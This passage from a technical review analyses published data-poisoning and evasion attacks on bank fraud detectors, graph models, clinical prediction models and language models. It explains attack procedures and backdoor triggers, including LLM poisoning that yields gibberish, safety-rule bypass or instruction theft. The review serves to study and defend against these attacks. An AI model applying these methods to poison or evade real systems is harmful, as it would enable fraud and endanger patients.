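Three of these researchers also worked on the 2023 study by Paladini and colleagues, which adds a detector that keeps learning. The study's Experiment 1 uses 470,950 transfers that customers of an Italian bank made between October 2014 and February 2015. Experts had checked that all of them were legitimate. The researchers added about 4,800 frauds, which made up about 1% of the resulting 475,767 transfers. At most 627 of the frauds were real. The others were synthetic and imitated two common schemes. In one, a thief logs in with stolen credentials. In the other, malware on the customer's device redirects a transfer the customer is making.

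The team trained six detectors on these data:

- logistic regression, which adds up weighted features;
- a support vector machine with a straight-line boundary;
- a small neural network;
- a random forest;
- XGBoost, which builds decision trees one after another so that each corrects the errors of those before it;
- an "active learning" system, which combines the random forest with a second model that scores how unusual a transfer looks.

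Before the attack, each detector caught between 90% and 94% of the ordinary frauds in the test data. The detectors then faced two months of simulated attacks, retraining weekly or every two weeks. Each retraining added the transfers that the detector had accepted to the training set, labelled as genuine.

The attack repeats four steps:

1. The attacker watches the victim's account, for example through malware, and learns when and how much the victim usually pays.
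2. The attacker drafts transfers that fit this pattern and tests them on the surrogate. If the surrogate rejects one, the attacker lowers the amount and tries again, and gives up once the transfer is no longer worth making.
3. The attacker submits the drafts that pass. If the bank's detector flags one, the bank freezes the account and the attacker loses that victim.
4. The attacker waits for the bank to retrain its detector, then starts again with larger sums.

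Paladini and colleagues tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. The black-box attacker has some of the victims' past transfers and an older dataset. The grey-box attacker also knows which features the detector uses and when it retrains. The white-box attacker knows everything and uses an exact copy of the detector as the surrogate. The researchers also tried three strategies, from cautious to greedy. This gave 108 combinations of detector, knowledge, strategy and update policy. They ran each combination three times, with thirty randomly chosen victims per run, and averaged the results.

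The "black-box" attacker knows more than the term suggests, because they have an older dataset of more than half a million transfers from the same bank, recorded in 2012 and 2013. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test an attacker with data from another source. A Politecnico di Milano thesis, *Improving Poisoning Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, extends the method to eight detectors and combines several models into one surrogate.

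### What the attacker took

Attackers with limited knowledge (black-box or grey-box) stole between €41,995 and €388,342 on average per simulated attack. Those with full knowledge stole up to €1,029,231 on average, or about €34,000 per victim. The table gives the results for retraining every two weeks, and each range covers the three strategies.

| Detector | Legitimate transfers flagged before the attack | Victims protected, limited knowledge | Takings, limited knowledge | Takings, full knowledge |
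|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | 9.4% | 83–90% | €47,000–63,000 | €213,000–328,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | 84–91% | €42,000–105,000 | €265,000–347,000 |
| XGBoost | 5.0% | 62–77% | €117,000–265,000 | €363,000–468,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | 53–70% | €188,000–388,000 | €362,000–871,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | 54–80% | €218,000–310,000 | €461,000–555,000 |
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | 57–67% | €187,000–350,000 | €836,000–1,029,000 |

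A bank can protect most of the victims and still lose a lot of money. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the surrogate rejected about nine out of ten drafts, and the bank's detector let through between 49% and 83% of the transfers the attacker submitted. The detector eventually flagged a transfer for 53% to 91% of the victims. The attacker could keep taking increasingly large sums from the rest until the two months ended.

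When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the detector flagged none of the frauds. This follows from the design, since an attacker with an exact copy of the detector submits only transactions it will accept. The amount stolen is more informative, because it shows how much money can get past the detector. For the random forest, this amount was about five to six times as high as in the black-box runs.

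Knowing only the features and the retraining schedule gave attackers no consistent advantage. Their best result rose from about €65,000 to €105,000 against the random forest but fell against XGBoost. Carminati and colleagues found much the same in 2020. A bank therefore gains little by hiding its list of features and much more by preventing attackers from obtaining the trained model.

Paladini and colleagues attribute the largest losses to the "shallower" models, which they say include logistic regression, the neural network and the support vector machine. Differences in false alarms may also explain the result, since the two detectors that lost the least money raised the most false alarms (first column of the table). The researchers had tuned each detector on a measure that penalises missed frauds heavily, without holding the number of false alarms equal. A random forest that flags 7.3%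 of legitimate transfers has an advantage over a support vector machine that flags 4.4%, whatever their internal structure. Determining which type of model resists the attack better would require repeating the comparison with the same number of alerts for each.

In the simulation, a single flagged transfer is enough to protect a victim. A real bank that couldn't check every alert would miss some of these transfers, so the simulation understates the losses in this respect. The false-alarm rates in the table amount to roughly 7,400 to 15,800 false alarms over the two months of the attack, or about 120 to 260 a day. By comparison, Carcillo and colleagues assumed that investigators could handle 100 alerts a day on a much larger stream of card payments.

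Another assumption, that only the detector can stop the fraud, favours the attacker and probably matters more. It means that no customer notices thousands of euros missing and no dispute corrects a label. If these frauds came to light within ten days, as most card frauds did in the 2022 measurements, many of the attacks would end after one or two rounds, and the reported frauds would enter the training set with the right label.

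### A hundred transfers among half a million

Paladini and colleagues report the amount of poison in ten-thousandths of a percent, so a "poisoning rate" of 114.89 means that the attacker's successful frauds made up 0.0115% of all transfers in the dataset. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the rates ranged from 114.89 to 239.55, or about 0.01% to 0.02% of the 475,767 transfers (55 to 114 transfers). With full knowledge, the attacker placed about 100 to 200 transfers.

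These numbers are small, but their share of all transfers may understate their effect on the model. The attack took place in the last two months of the data, and 114 transfers are about 0.07% of the traffic in that period. But a fraud detector has few examples of fraud to learn from, and 55 to 114 frauds labeled "genuine" equal between 1% and 2.5% of the roughly 4,800 frauds in the dataset. They might matter more than that if they resemble a kind of fraud the detector has rarely seen.

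Lunghi and colleagues doubt that fraudsters can inject enough payments to affect training, but concede that a bank could make this easier by giving recent data extra weight when it retrains. The detectors in Experiment 1 favored recent data only mildly, with a transfer losing half its weight in about four months. If transfers are spread evenly over the five months of data, one from the attack period counts about 25% more than the average transfer, which barely changes the proportions.

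The experiment therefore addresses only part of their objection. It showed that about a hundred well-chosen transfers were enough to make the fraud profitable, but not whether they were enough to change what the detector had learned.

### Evasion, a changed profile or a changed model?

The attacker's money could have come from three sources. The first is evasion, because the detector would have missed some of these frauds even if the attacker had made no earlier attacks.

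The second is the change in the customer's spending profile, which makes later frauds look less unusual even without retraining. The detectors in Experiment 1 used features that shift in this way, such as the total sent in the past week and the average sent to the same country in the past two weeks. The detectors computed these features from transfers the bank believed to be legitimate, which included the accepted frauds.

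The third source is poisoning in the full sense, where the retrained model accepts transfers that it would otherwise have flagged.

The researchers could not separate the third source from the other two because every run in Experiment 1 retrained the detector, weekly or every two weeks, on data that included the attacker's transfers. They would have needed a detector that never retrained, or one that retrained without those transfers. They also did not test a poisoned model and a clean one on the same transfers, which would have shown directly whether the decision boundary had moved.

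They report that the attacker's takings grew by an average of 21% to 128% a week with limited knowledge. Under each strategy, the attacker makes more and larger transfers in every new round, so takings would grow in the same way against a locked model, as long as it kept accepting some of the frauds. The growth therefore does not by itself show that the model became more lenient.

In the 2020 study by Carminati and colleagues, which tested evasion without retraining, the random forest missed 60% to 63% of the frauds that a black-box attacker submitted. In the 2023 experiment, where the random forest retrained on poisoned data, it missed 49% to 62%. If poisoning had made a large difference, the second range might have been higher. However, the two studies used different victims, amounts, features and alert thresholds, so this comparison can't establish how much poisoning mattered.

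A better test would run the same attacker against the same victims three times. In the first run, the bank would keep its original model. In the second, it would retrain without the attacker's transfers but still count them in the customers' profiles. In the third, it would retrain on everything, as in Experiment 1. Comparing the second and third runs would measure the effect of poisoning, and comparing the first and second would measure how much ordinary retraining helps the bank keep up with its customers' habits.

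### Weekly or two-weekly retraining

Paladini and colleagues found "no substantial differences" between weekly and two-weekly retraining. If retraining contributed to the attacker's success, more frequent retraining should help the attacker more, but these two schedules may be too similar to show the effect. An accepted fraud waits on average three and a half days to enter the model under weekly retraining and seven days under two-weekly retraining. Over a two-month attack, the extra three and a half days may not matter much even if poisoning is effective. As with the running average, the speed of learning affects when the poison takes effect more than how far it can eventually shift the model.

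The one clear exception was the neural network when the attacker had full knowledge of it. Weekly retraining raised the takings to between €728,843 and €913,697, compared with between €461,355 and €555,422 when retraining took place every two weeks. The other detectors showed no such increase. This may be partly because the attacker begins a new round after each retraining, so a weekly schedule allows about twice as many rounds. Each round brings larger transfers and a new exact copy of the model to search for blind spots. Both would help the attacker even if the earlier frauds had not changed the model.

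Chance may also have played a part. In a later experiment, the same neural network, retrained every two weeks, lost about €698,000 on average after the researchers had added an ineffective defence. They attribute such swings to the choice of victims. They ran each combination only three times and did not publish the spread, so even fairly large differences between two cells of the results may mean little.

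The experiment therefore gives no reason to prefer weekly or two-weekly retraining on security grounds. Its results also can't be extended to the nightly retraining that Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe for card payments, or to models that learn after every sample.

### An online shop where customers help set the labels

In Experiment 1, the attacker depends on the bank to apply the wrong label, but online shops can give attackers more direct control over labels. F-Secure's *Data poisoning in action* (2021) describes a shop that trains a model to predict whether a customer will pay for an order. Anyone who pays for some orders and leaves others unpaid creates labelled training samples. A customer can change an order's label from "fraudulent" to "legitimate" by paying late, and might be able to do the same by complaining to customer support.

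The attacker can build up a good record by placing and paying for several orders with a certain name, address and other details. After the shop retrains its model, they place similar orders without paying. Unlike the thief in the bank example, this attacker supplies samples whose labels are true at the time. The attack costs the price of the paid orders, minus what the goods are worth to the attacker.

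The experiment was far simpler than a real shop's fraud detection. Samuel Marchal of F-Secure generated 200 data points, each with two features and one of two labels, and trained two models on them. One was logistic regression, which divides the points with a straight line, and the other was a support vector machine that can draw a curved boundary. Marchal then used an optimisation method to find the poison points that would do the most damage to each model. He assumed that the attacker knew, at least roughly, the model and its training data.

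The first attack was a denial-of-service attack, also called indiscriminate poisoning. It reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 91.5% to 53%, little better than chance, and that of the support vector machine from 95% to 81.5%. Each attack took 100 poison points, according to Help Net Security's *How data manipulation could be used to trick fraud detection algorithms*, which gives 56% instead of 53% for logistic regression. The poison points made up a third of the final training set.

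The second attack was meant to get one chosen point misclassified. F-Secure calls this a backdoor, but by NIST's definitions it was targeted poisoning, because it had no trigger that would work on other points. This time the simpler model was harder to poison, with logistic regression requiring 21 poison points and the support vector machine 12.

Both results follow from the shapes of the boundaries. A straight boundary can fit a misplaced point only by tilting, which changes how the model classifies many other points. Enough poison can tilt it so far that the model becomes useless, but the clean data around a target limits the effect of a few poison points placed nearby. A curved boundary can bend around a small group of poison points without moving elsewhere, which protects the model's overall accuracy but makes it easier for an attacker to get a chosen case misclassified.

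This seems to conflict with Experiment 1, where the attack was also targeted and the simpler models lost the most money, but the two results measure different things. F-Secure counted the points needed to change a model, while the bank simulation counted all the money stolen, including from frauds that the original model would have missed. The support vector machines also differed, because only the one in the bank simulation had a straight boundary. F-Secure's explanation is plausible for a retrained bank detector, but a two-feature example with models trained only once can't confirm it. The proportions are also far from realistic, since even the 12 points were nearly 6% of the training data.

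### Attacks on detectors that use graphs

Many newer fraud detectors analyse networks of accounts as well as individual payments. These networks are represented as graphs, in which each account is a node and each payment between two accounts is a link. A graph neural network scores a node or a payment by combining its features with information from its neighbours. Criminals can therefore influence the scores by opening new accounts or rerouting money, as well as by changing the amount and time of a payment.

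Most recent attacks on these detectors are evasion attacks. In *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks*, Choi, Kim and Whang (2024) simulate gangs that add fake nodes to make their members look honest. The attacker sees the graph and some of the labels, trains a surrogate model, and then chooses the features and links of all the fake nodes together. The detector has finished training and does not change.

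The attack's success varied widely across the three datasets, none of which contains payments. Against CARE-GNN, a detector built to find camouflaged fraudsters, the share of missed frauds rose from 48% to 88% on a graph of fake news and from 30% to 56% on a graph of online reviews. It rose only from 16% to 19% on medical-insurance claims, the dataset closest to financial fraud. The attack was less effective against another detector, GAGA, on the reviews but more effective on the insurance claims, where the share of missed frauds rose from 16% to 27%. In the fake-news graph, larger gangs gained more from the attack than smaller ones.

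Heijmans, Bilgi and colleagues (2026) simulate attacks on money-laundering detectors in *Towards Adversarially Robust Multigraph Neural Networks for Financial Crime Analysis*. Earlier attack methods merged all the payments between two accounts into a single link. Heijmans and colleagues keep each payment separate and let the attacker redirect a limited number of them to new recipients. They also penalise attacks that change how often money returns to its sender directly or through one intermediary, because a bank could notice a sudden change. Their optimised attacks reduced detection much more than simple alterations made without using information from the model.

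This attack is also evasion, since the model's parameters stay fixed. The attacker knows all the parameters and can redirect any payment in the network, including payments between strangers, which no launderer could do. Heijmans and colleagues therefore present the attack as a worst case.

Two other recent papers deal with evasion. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) describes a tool that checks whether any change within set limits can alter a model's prediction. On fraud graphs from Amazon and Yelp, changing a single attribute could cause a wrong prediction in up to 75.8% of the cases checked. *When Is a Relation Worth Trusting?* (2026) also uses data from Amazon and Yelp, and trains one of its detectors against simulated attacks. It selects the final version of that detector partly by how well it performs on attacked validation cases,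 which prepares the detector for manipulated inputs rather than for poisoned training data.

Backdoor attacks, by contrast, poison the training of graph models. *HeteroBA* (2025) plants triggers in graphs that contain several kinds of node, such as customers, accounts and transactions. *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack* (2025) uses a particular chain of links as the trigger. In its example, a poisoned model treats any cryptocurrency account as legitimate if it is connected to a certain other account through a shared smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain. A criminal could activate the backdoor by using that contract. Both papers use finance as an illustration, and attacks that poison a graph-based detector of payment fraud still seem to be rare.

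The closest test of poisoned training on financial graph data is in *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026), which proposes a detector that learns what legitimate accounts look like. The detector needs no fraud labels, but it assumes that its training data are legitimate. To see what happens when they aren't, the researchers mixed known frauds into the training data and refitted the detector. They also mixed known frauds into the data used to set its alarm threshold.

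On XBlock, a cryptocurrency dataset, the detector at first caught 80.5% of the frauds in one type of camouflage attack. It caught 68.2% with 5% fraud in the training data and 39.0% with 10%. Three other types of attack remained fully detectable. On Reddit data, detection of the same camouflage attack did not clearly decline, even with 10% fraud.

A change in the threshold may explain part of the drop on XBlock. As the share of fraud rose, false alarms on legitimate accounts fell from 4.6% to 2.7%, while the detector's ability to rank frauds above legitimate accounts stayed almost the same. The detector had apparently become less likely to flag any account, fraudulent or legitimate. An operator who checks the threshold against a small set of verified accounts might notice this.

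The added frauds were ordinary ones, not optimised to do damage, so they are more like unreported frauds, which a bank labels as genuine by default, than like a planned attack. A skilled attacker might achieve the same effect with fewer samples. But adding each available fraud only once, which made up 0.8% of the XBlock training data, did not reduce detection of the camouflage attack. That share is more than thirty times the largest that the limited-knowledge attacker reached in the bank simulation.

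## Laboratory attacks on clinical prediction models, image classifiers and language models

Experiments on clinical models are usually simpler than the bank simulation. Researchers add false records to a training set, train a model on it, and compare that model with one trained on clean data. This isolates the change in the model, which Paladini and colleagues could not do in Experiment 1. But the researchers insert the false records themselves, so they don't test whether anyone could get them into a hospital's records. They also usually train each model only once.

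### False patient records

In *Systematic Poisoning Attacks on and Defenses for Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Mozaffari Kermani, Sur-Kolay and colleagues (2015) describe an early attack on medical data that works with many learning algorithms. The attacker adds generated records to the training set, which either make the model favour a chosen class or cause errors in general. They tested the attack with six algorithms on five healthcare datasets. The attacker can work from summary statistics of the training data, and in some cases without any access to the data, though the attack is then less effective.

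According to the paper, the attacks can be applied to both fixed and evolving datasets, but this does not establish how much damage builds up over a series of updates.

### Warfarin doses

Warfarin, a blood thinner, is a popular test case because the right dose varies between patients and errors are dangerous. Too much causes bleeding, and too little lets clots form. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, used a public dataset of 5,700 patients to predict each patient's weekly dose from demographic details, genetic variants and other medicines. They trained on a third of a 1,400-record subset.

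In their strongest attack, a white-box attacker builds false patients in four steps:

1. Copy some real patients and set their doses to the opposite end of the permitted range.
2. Fit the model with these patients included.
3. Calculate which small changes to each false patient's features and dose would increase the model's error most, and make them without leaving the permitted range.
4. Repeat until the error stops growing.

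The researchers attacked ridge regression and LASSO, two forms of linear regression that penalise large weights. When false patients made up 20% of the training set, the predicted doses moved as follows:

| Share of patients | Ridge: dose changed by at least | LASSO: dose changed by at least |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 32% | 37% |
| 75% | 88% | 93% |
| 50% | 151% | 139% |
| 25% | 274% | 224% |
| 10% | 460% | 359% |

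The paper's text calls the 139% increase an average, but it is the median. The median dose before the attack was 30 mg a week, and a 139% increase would raise it to about 72 mg. Many clinicians would question such a jump, and patients on warfarin have regular blood tests that would reveal an overdose. An attacker who wanted to do lasting harm would probably aim for smaller errors.

A fifth of the training set is also a lot for an attacker to control. With 8% of the training set poisoned, half of the doses still changed by 75% or more. Based on the data split the researchers describe, that is about 40 false patients among 467 real ones, a small number mainly because the training set was small.

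Jagielski and colleagues also tested an attacker who has no access to the training data and prepares the poison on a substitute dataset. On the warfarin data, this attack produced 9% more error than the original attack against LASSO and 30% more against ridge regression. Keeping the patient records secret would therefore not have protected the model, although this attacker still knew the features and the learning algorithm.

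*Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger, 2020) describes an attacker who has less knowledge and uses much less poisoned data. The attacker has a small dataset of similar patients and knows the range of plausible doses, but does not know what kind of model the developer will train. The attacker picks the patients whose doses could move furthest within that range and changes each dose to the end of the range farthest from its original value, leaving the other features unchanged.

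With 2% poison, the median error of seven models rose by 29%, and the number of acceptable doses (those within 20% of the correct dose) fell by 21%. Error rose by 15% to 32% in six of the models, but by less than 1% in the one trained with Huber regression, which limits the influence of records that fit badly. Jagielski and colleagues had proposed a stricter defence called TRIM, which repeatedly refits the model on the records with the smallest errors.

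Müller and colleagues chose 2% because one dishonest contributor could supply about that much of the warfarin dataset, which pools records from 59 contributors who supplied 1.7% each on average. In a dataset of 5,700 patients, 2% is about 115 records. A single clinician in a large hospital would find it harder to reach that share.

Both groups attacked fixed training sets, so neither experiment tested a model that is regularly refitted. The running-average formula suggests that if a consortium refitted its model every year and one member kept sending 2% false records, the error would rise and level off, then fade after the member stopped.

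### A trigger made of missing values

The warfarin attacks are indiscriminate, so a developer who tests the model on trustworthy patient data has a good chance of noticing them. A model with a backdoor would probably pass such a test.

Joe, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, built a trigger from the gaps in intensive-care records. The software that prepares the data arranges a patient's first 48 hours in a grid, with one row per hour and one column for each of 17 clinical variables. Staff in an emergency cannot measure everything, and on average about 57% of the cells are empty. The software fills each empty cell with the last measured value, or with a default if there is none. It also produces a second grid, called a mask, that marks which of the 816 cells contain real measurements. Developers give the model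 both grids because the choice of what to measure, and when, helps predict the outcome.

The attacker chooses one mask as the trigger. They then delete some measurements and fill in others in some training records so that the gaps match the mask, and reverse those records' labels. Because a random pattern of gaps would look odd to anyone who inspected the records, Joe and colleagues generated the trigger with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data.

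The researchers tested the attack on MIMIC-III, a public database of 61,293 hospital stays at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Four models, including a linear model and two recurrent neural networks, predicted whether a patient would die in hospital. The attack could make a model predict death for patients who would survive, or survival for patients who would die. The second kind of error is more dangerous, since it could delay treatment.

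The attack worked 98% of the time against the linear model when 0.4% of the training records were poisoned. An earlier backdoor attack on medical data needed 3% to do as well. Poisoning 2% of the records lowered the area under the precision-recall curve, a score from 0 to 1 that suits rare outcomes, by up to 0.45 on records that carried the trigger. Raising the share to 5% made little further difference. On clean records the score fell by only about 0.01 on average, so the countermeasures that Mozaffari Kermani and colleagues proposed, which look for deviations in accuracy measures, would have little to detect.

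Joe and colleagues trained each model on a fixed poisoned dataset and repeated the experiment ten times with new triggers. They consider an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset or runs the cloud service on which a developer trains. Such an attacker could plant the backdoor fairly easily, but using it is harder because someone has to make a real patient's record match the trigger by deleting some readings and adding others across two days. A person with that much access could also falsify the vital signs directly, without poisoning the training data, although a nurse or doctor would be more likely to notice a false blood pressure than a missing one.

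Attackers can also place a trigger in clinicians' notes. *BadCLM* (2024) fine-tuned four clinical language models to predict deaths in the same database, after inserting a trigger into some of the training samples and changing their labels. It reports that the models were highly vulnerable to the attack.

### From digits to medical images

Images are the classic target for backdoors. The trigger in Khan and Abusaqer's digit experiment was a white square. On a chest X-ray, it might be a small mark near the edge, where films often already carry text and side markers. The attacker would add the mark to some training scans that show pneumonia, label them healthy, and later add the same mark to any scan they want the model to classify as healthy.

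This attack could be harder in a hospital than on a set of digits. Software may crop, resize or compress the scan, which can remove a faint trigger. A radiologist who rereads a poisoned scan will see the pneumonia and the wrong label, so the attacker would need either a clean-label method or a department that does not recheck its training data. The attacker also has to get the trigger onto the later scan, which requires access to the scanner, the image archive or the patient. A hospital therefore can't use the digit experiment to estimate how many scans an attacker would need.

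### Medical misinformation in language models

Large language models learn from text, much of it from the open internet. An attacker may be able to poison a model just by publishing false text where developers will collect it, without access to a hospital.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated a data-poisoning attack on The Pile, a popular dataset for training language models. They replaced 0.001% of its tokens (words and word fragments) with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors, but they matched models trained on the original data on the open-source benchmarks that developers use to evaluate medical language models.

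*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of the field, reports that harmful completions increased by 4.8%. The attack used no trigger, so the model gave slightly worse answers to anyone who asked about the affected subjects. Even this small increase could matter in a system with many users, and the benchmarks did not detect it. Alber and colleagues also built a screen that checks a model's answers against a database of medical relationships. They studied one poisoned collection and did not include a later stream of corrections from users or patients.

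In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) tried to make BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical text, recommend the wrong treatments. They attacked both the original model and a version they had fine-tuned on 65,000 clinical notes from breast cancer patients at the Mayo Clinic.

The researchers generated the poison by asking another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, to answer medical questions and include a chosen word in each answer. The answers were fluent and looked honest. One chosen word was "mesna", the name of a drug that protects the bladder during certain kinds of chemotherapy. After fine-tuning on the poisoned answers, BioGPT recommended mesna for diarrhoea instead of the reference answer, loperamide, and gave a plausible explanation of how mesna worked.

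Das and colleagues call the inserted word a trigger, but it appears in the model's answer and the user doesn't have to type it. By NIST's definitions, the attack is targeted poisoning, not a backdoor. Their second attack edits the model's parameters directly instead of poisoning data, so it requires access to the model.

Das and colleagues poisoned each model in one round of fine-tuning. The poisoned models used the chosen words much more often than clean ones did, but the researchers don't report how many samples they poisoned, so their results don't show how few would be enough. They conclude that standard measures of text quality would hardly reveal the attack, and their figures support this for fluency and coherence. However, a score for overlap with the reference answers fell from 1.00 to 0.73 for the version trained on Mayo Clinic notes, so an evaluator with good reference answers might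 have noticed.

### About 250 documents

Most poisoning studies report the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Even a tiny share of a large language model's training data is a vast amount of text, so the largest models seem the safest. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing the size of the models and their training sets.

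They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

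The backdoor was meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. To measure success, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity is high when text is hard to predict, and an increase of 50 meant that the text had visibly broken down.

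The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on models of every size, raising perplexity by more than 200. Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training set and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The share for the largest model is about a sixth of the share Alber and colleagues used.

Two further experiments showed the same pattern. In the first, Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen so far. Packing many of them into the same batch made the attack less efficient. They suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the rule, however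 many poisoned samples each update includes.

The second experiment concerned fine-tuning, which is closer to what a hospital might do with a purchased model. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger followed. Raising the number of clean samples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public interface.

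### Why the number may not apply to a risk score

The result applies to backdoors whose trigger hardly ever occurs in clean text, so it doesn't show that 250 samples can poison any model. Adding clean data does little to weaken such a backdoor, because almost none of that data shows normal behavior after the trigger. If honest data do contain such examples, each additional one weakens the backdoor.

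A small calculation makes the difference clear. Suppose a linear risk model has one yes-or-no feature that is "yes" for *k* false records and *m* honest ones. The rest of the model already predicts the honest records correctly, and the attacker wants this feature to change the score by Δ. Fitting the weight *w* by least squares means minimising *k*(Δ − *w*)² + *mw*², which gives

*w* = Δ × *k*/(*k* + *m*)

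With 250 false records, the attacker achieves the following share of the intended change:

| Honest records | Pattern that no honest patient has | Pattern found in 1% of honest patients | No pattern: all honest patients count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% | 71% | 2.4% |
| 100,000 | 100% | 20% | 0.25% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 2.4% | 0.025% |

The first column of percentages resembles the language-model backdoor, where only the number of poisoned samples matters. The last column resembles the running average in the mathematical analysis, where the shift depends on the attacker's share. The warfarin attacks are closer to the last column, since data from real patients with similar features contradicts the false doses.

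Clinical risk models tend to offer fewer unused patterns than language does. An attacker can invent a new phrase, but can't add a column to the hospital's database and so has to find a rare combination of values in the existing columns. Joe and colleagues' mask is one solution, because a specific arrangement of missing values across 816 cells is unlikely to occur by chance. A score that uses only age, blood pressure and four laboratory results offers far fewer usable combinations, particularly if the model only adds up the features and cannot learn a separate rule for a combination of them.

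Even if no genuine record contains the pattern, the number of false records an attacker needs can grow with the size of the dataset. Many risk models penalise large weights. If the developer averages the squared error over *N* records and adds a penalty λ*w*², the weight for the first case becomes Δ × *k*/(*k* + λ*N*). With λ = 0.001, 250 false records achieve 96% of the intended change among 10,000 records, but only 20% among a million. Decision trees can have a similar safeguard. If a developer requires every final group to contain at least 0.1% of the data, 250 records in a million are too few to form their own group.

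A poisoned document also provides more training examples than a poisoned patient record, which supplies one label in a mortality dataset. Language models learn by predicting each successive token, so each poisoned document in the gibberish experiment supplied hundreds of examples of the behaviour the attacker wanted.

The number may not hold for more complicated aims either. Producing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and Souly and colleagues say they tested only a narrow range of backdoors, leaving open whether more complex behaviour would need more poison. An attacker who wants a model to recommend the wrong drug only for patients with a certain combination of illnesses has to teach it a more precise rule. One who wants to change everyone's answers has to compete with all the correct text on the subject.

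Extending the number to other clinical systems is therefore an inference. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) does this when it describes a hypothetical radiology model corrupted by 250 images in a million. Some image models might be corrupted by so few images, since an image has plenty of room for an unusual trigger, but the experiments on text can't establish that.

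The finding still matters to hospitals that use language models. If an assistant learns from clinicians' edits, the developer can't assume that a growing number of honest edits will dilute a few hundred malicious ones.

### What happens when training continues

A model that keeps learning may lose a backdoor as clean data arrive. Souly and colleagues tested this by training Pythia until the language-switching backdoor worked almost every time, then continuing on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poison into the earlier batches, even though all the mixtures had worked equally well at first. The backdoor from one mixture initially faded faster than that from another but was stronger after 3,000 steps. With only three mixtures to compare, the researchers drew no general rule.

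*Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) tested whether poisoning survives a larger change in training. The study poisoned the initial training data of models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters, then put the models through the later stages that turn a raw model into a chatbot. It tried four attacks: making the model produce gibberish, changing the views it expresses, bypassing its safety rules and stealing its instructions. With 0.1% of the initial data poisoned, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the later stages. The gibberish attack still had an effect at 0.001%.

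So further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, but developers cannot rely on it to remove one. These experiments are closer to continuous learning than the single training runs on clinical data, because the model changes again after the attack. An important difference from a hospital's update cycle is that the researchers chose the later data, and the poisoned model did not influence it.

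### When the model affects its own labels

The feedback that Balcarcel and colleagues describe in intensive care involves no attacker, but the same mechanism could preserve or enlarge the effect of poisoned data.

A simple calculation gives a sense of how this could work. Suppose that a sepsis tool trained on correct labels misses 10% of cases. When it misses one, clinicians often find the sepsis themselves, but in a share *a* of the missed cases they accept the low score and the patient's record never mentions sepsis. The hospital then retrains the tool on the latest records. If each case with a missing diagnosis causes one additional miss in the next version, the share of missed cases *M* follows

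*M*(*t* + 1) = 10% + *a* × *M*(*t*)

The share can rise without any tampering. If clinicians accept half of the wrong scores, it rises from 10% to 15% after one update, then to 17.5% and 18.75%, and settles at 20%. If they accept 80%, it settles at 50%.

Suppose a dishonest employee removes the diagnosis from enough records to add two percentage points of misses at every update. With *a* at 50%, the share of missed cases settles at 24%, four points higher than without the attack. With *a* at 80%, the attack adds ten points. In general, the feedback multiplies the effect of a steady attack by 1/(1 − *a*).

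If the employee tampers with only one batch, the effect fades gradually. When *a* is 50%, the attack adds two points to the next version, one point to the version after that, and half a point to the third. When *a* is 80%, more than half of the original effect remains three versions after the first poisoned one. Removing the employee's records from the training set would not remove the later false labels, because those come from clinicians who acted in good faith.

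Real systems could do better or worse than this. A hospital that keeps older records in the training set dilutes the new errors, at least for a time. Some patients return sicker, and staff then add the missed diagnosis. Scattered label errors may partly cancel out, as they did for the random forest in the digit experiment. But missed patients often resemble one another, and a model can learn a consistent error much more easily than a random one.

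The feedback also complicates experiments on clinical models that learn repeatedly. If researchers compared a poisoned, regularly updated model with a locked one, they would blame the attacker for errors caused by the model's own advice. They need a second model that goes through the same updates without the poison, with clinicians responding to its scores in the same way. In the example above, comparison with the locked model would attribute 14 percentage points of damage to the attacker, who caused only four.

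## Experiments on models trained jointly by several hospitals or banks

A single hospital may see only a few cases of a rare disease, and money launderers spread funds over many banks so that none sees the whole pattern. Pooling the records would help, but privacy law often prevents it. In federated learning, each institution trains a shared model on its own records and sends only the parameter changes to a coordinating server. A dishonest or hacked member can therefore influence the model from its own computers, where nobody else can inspect the data.

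### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, each with four steps:

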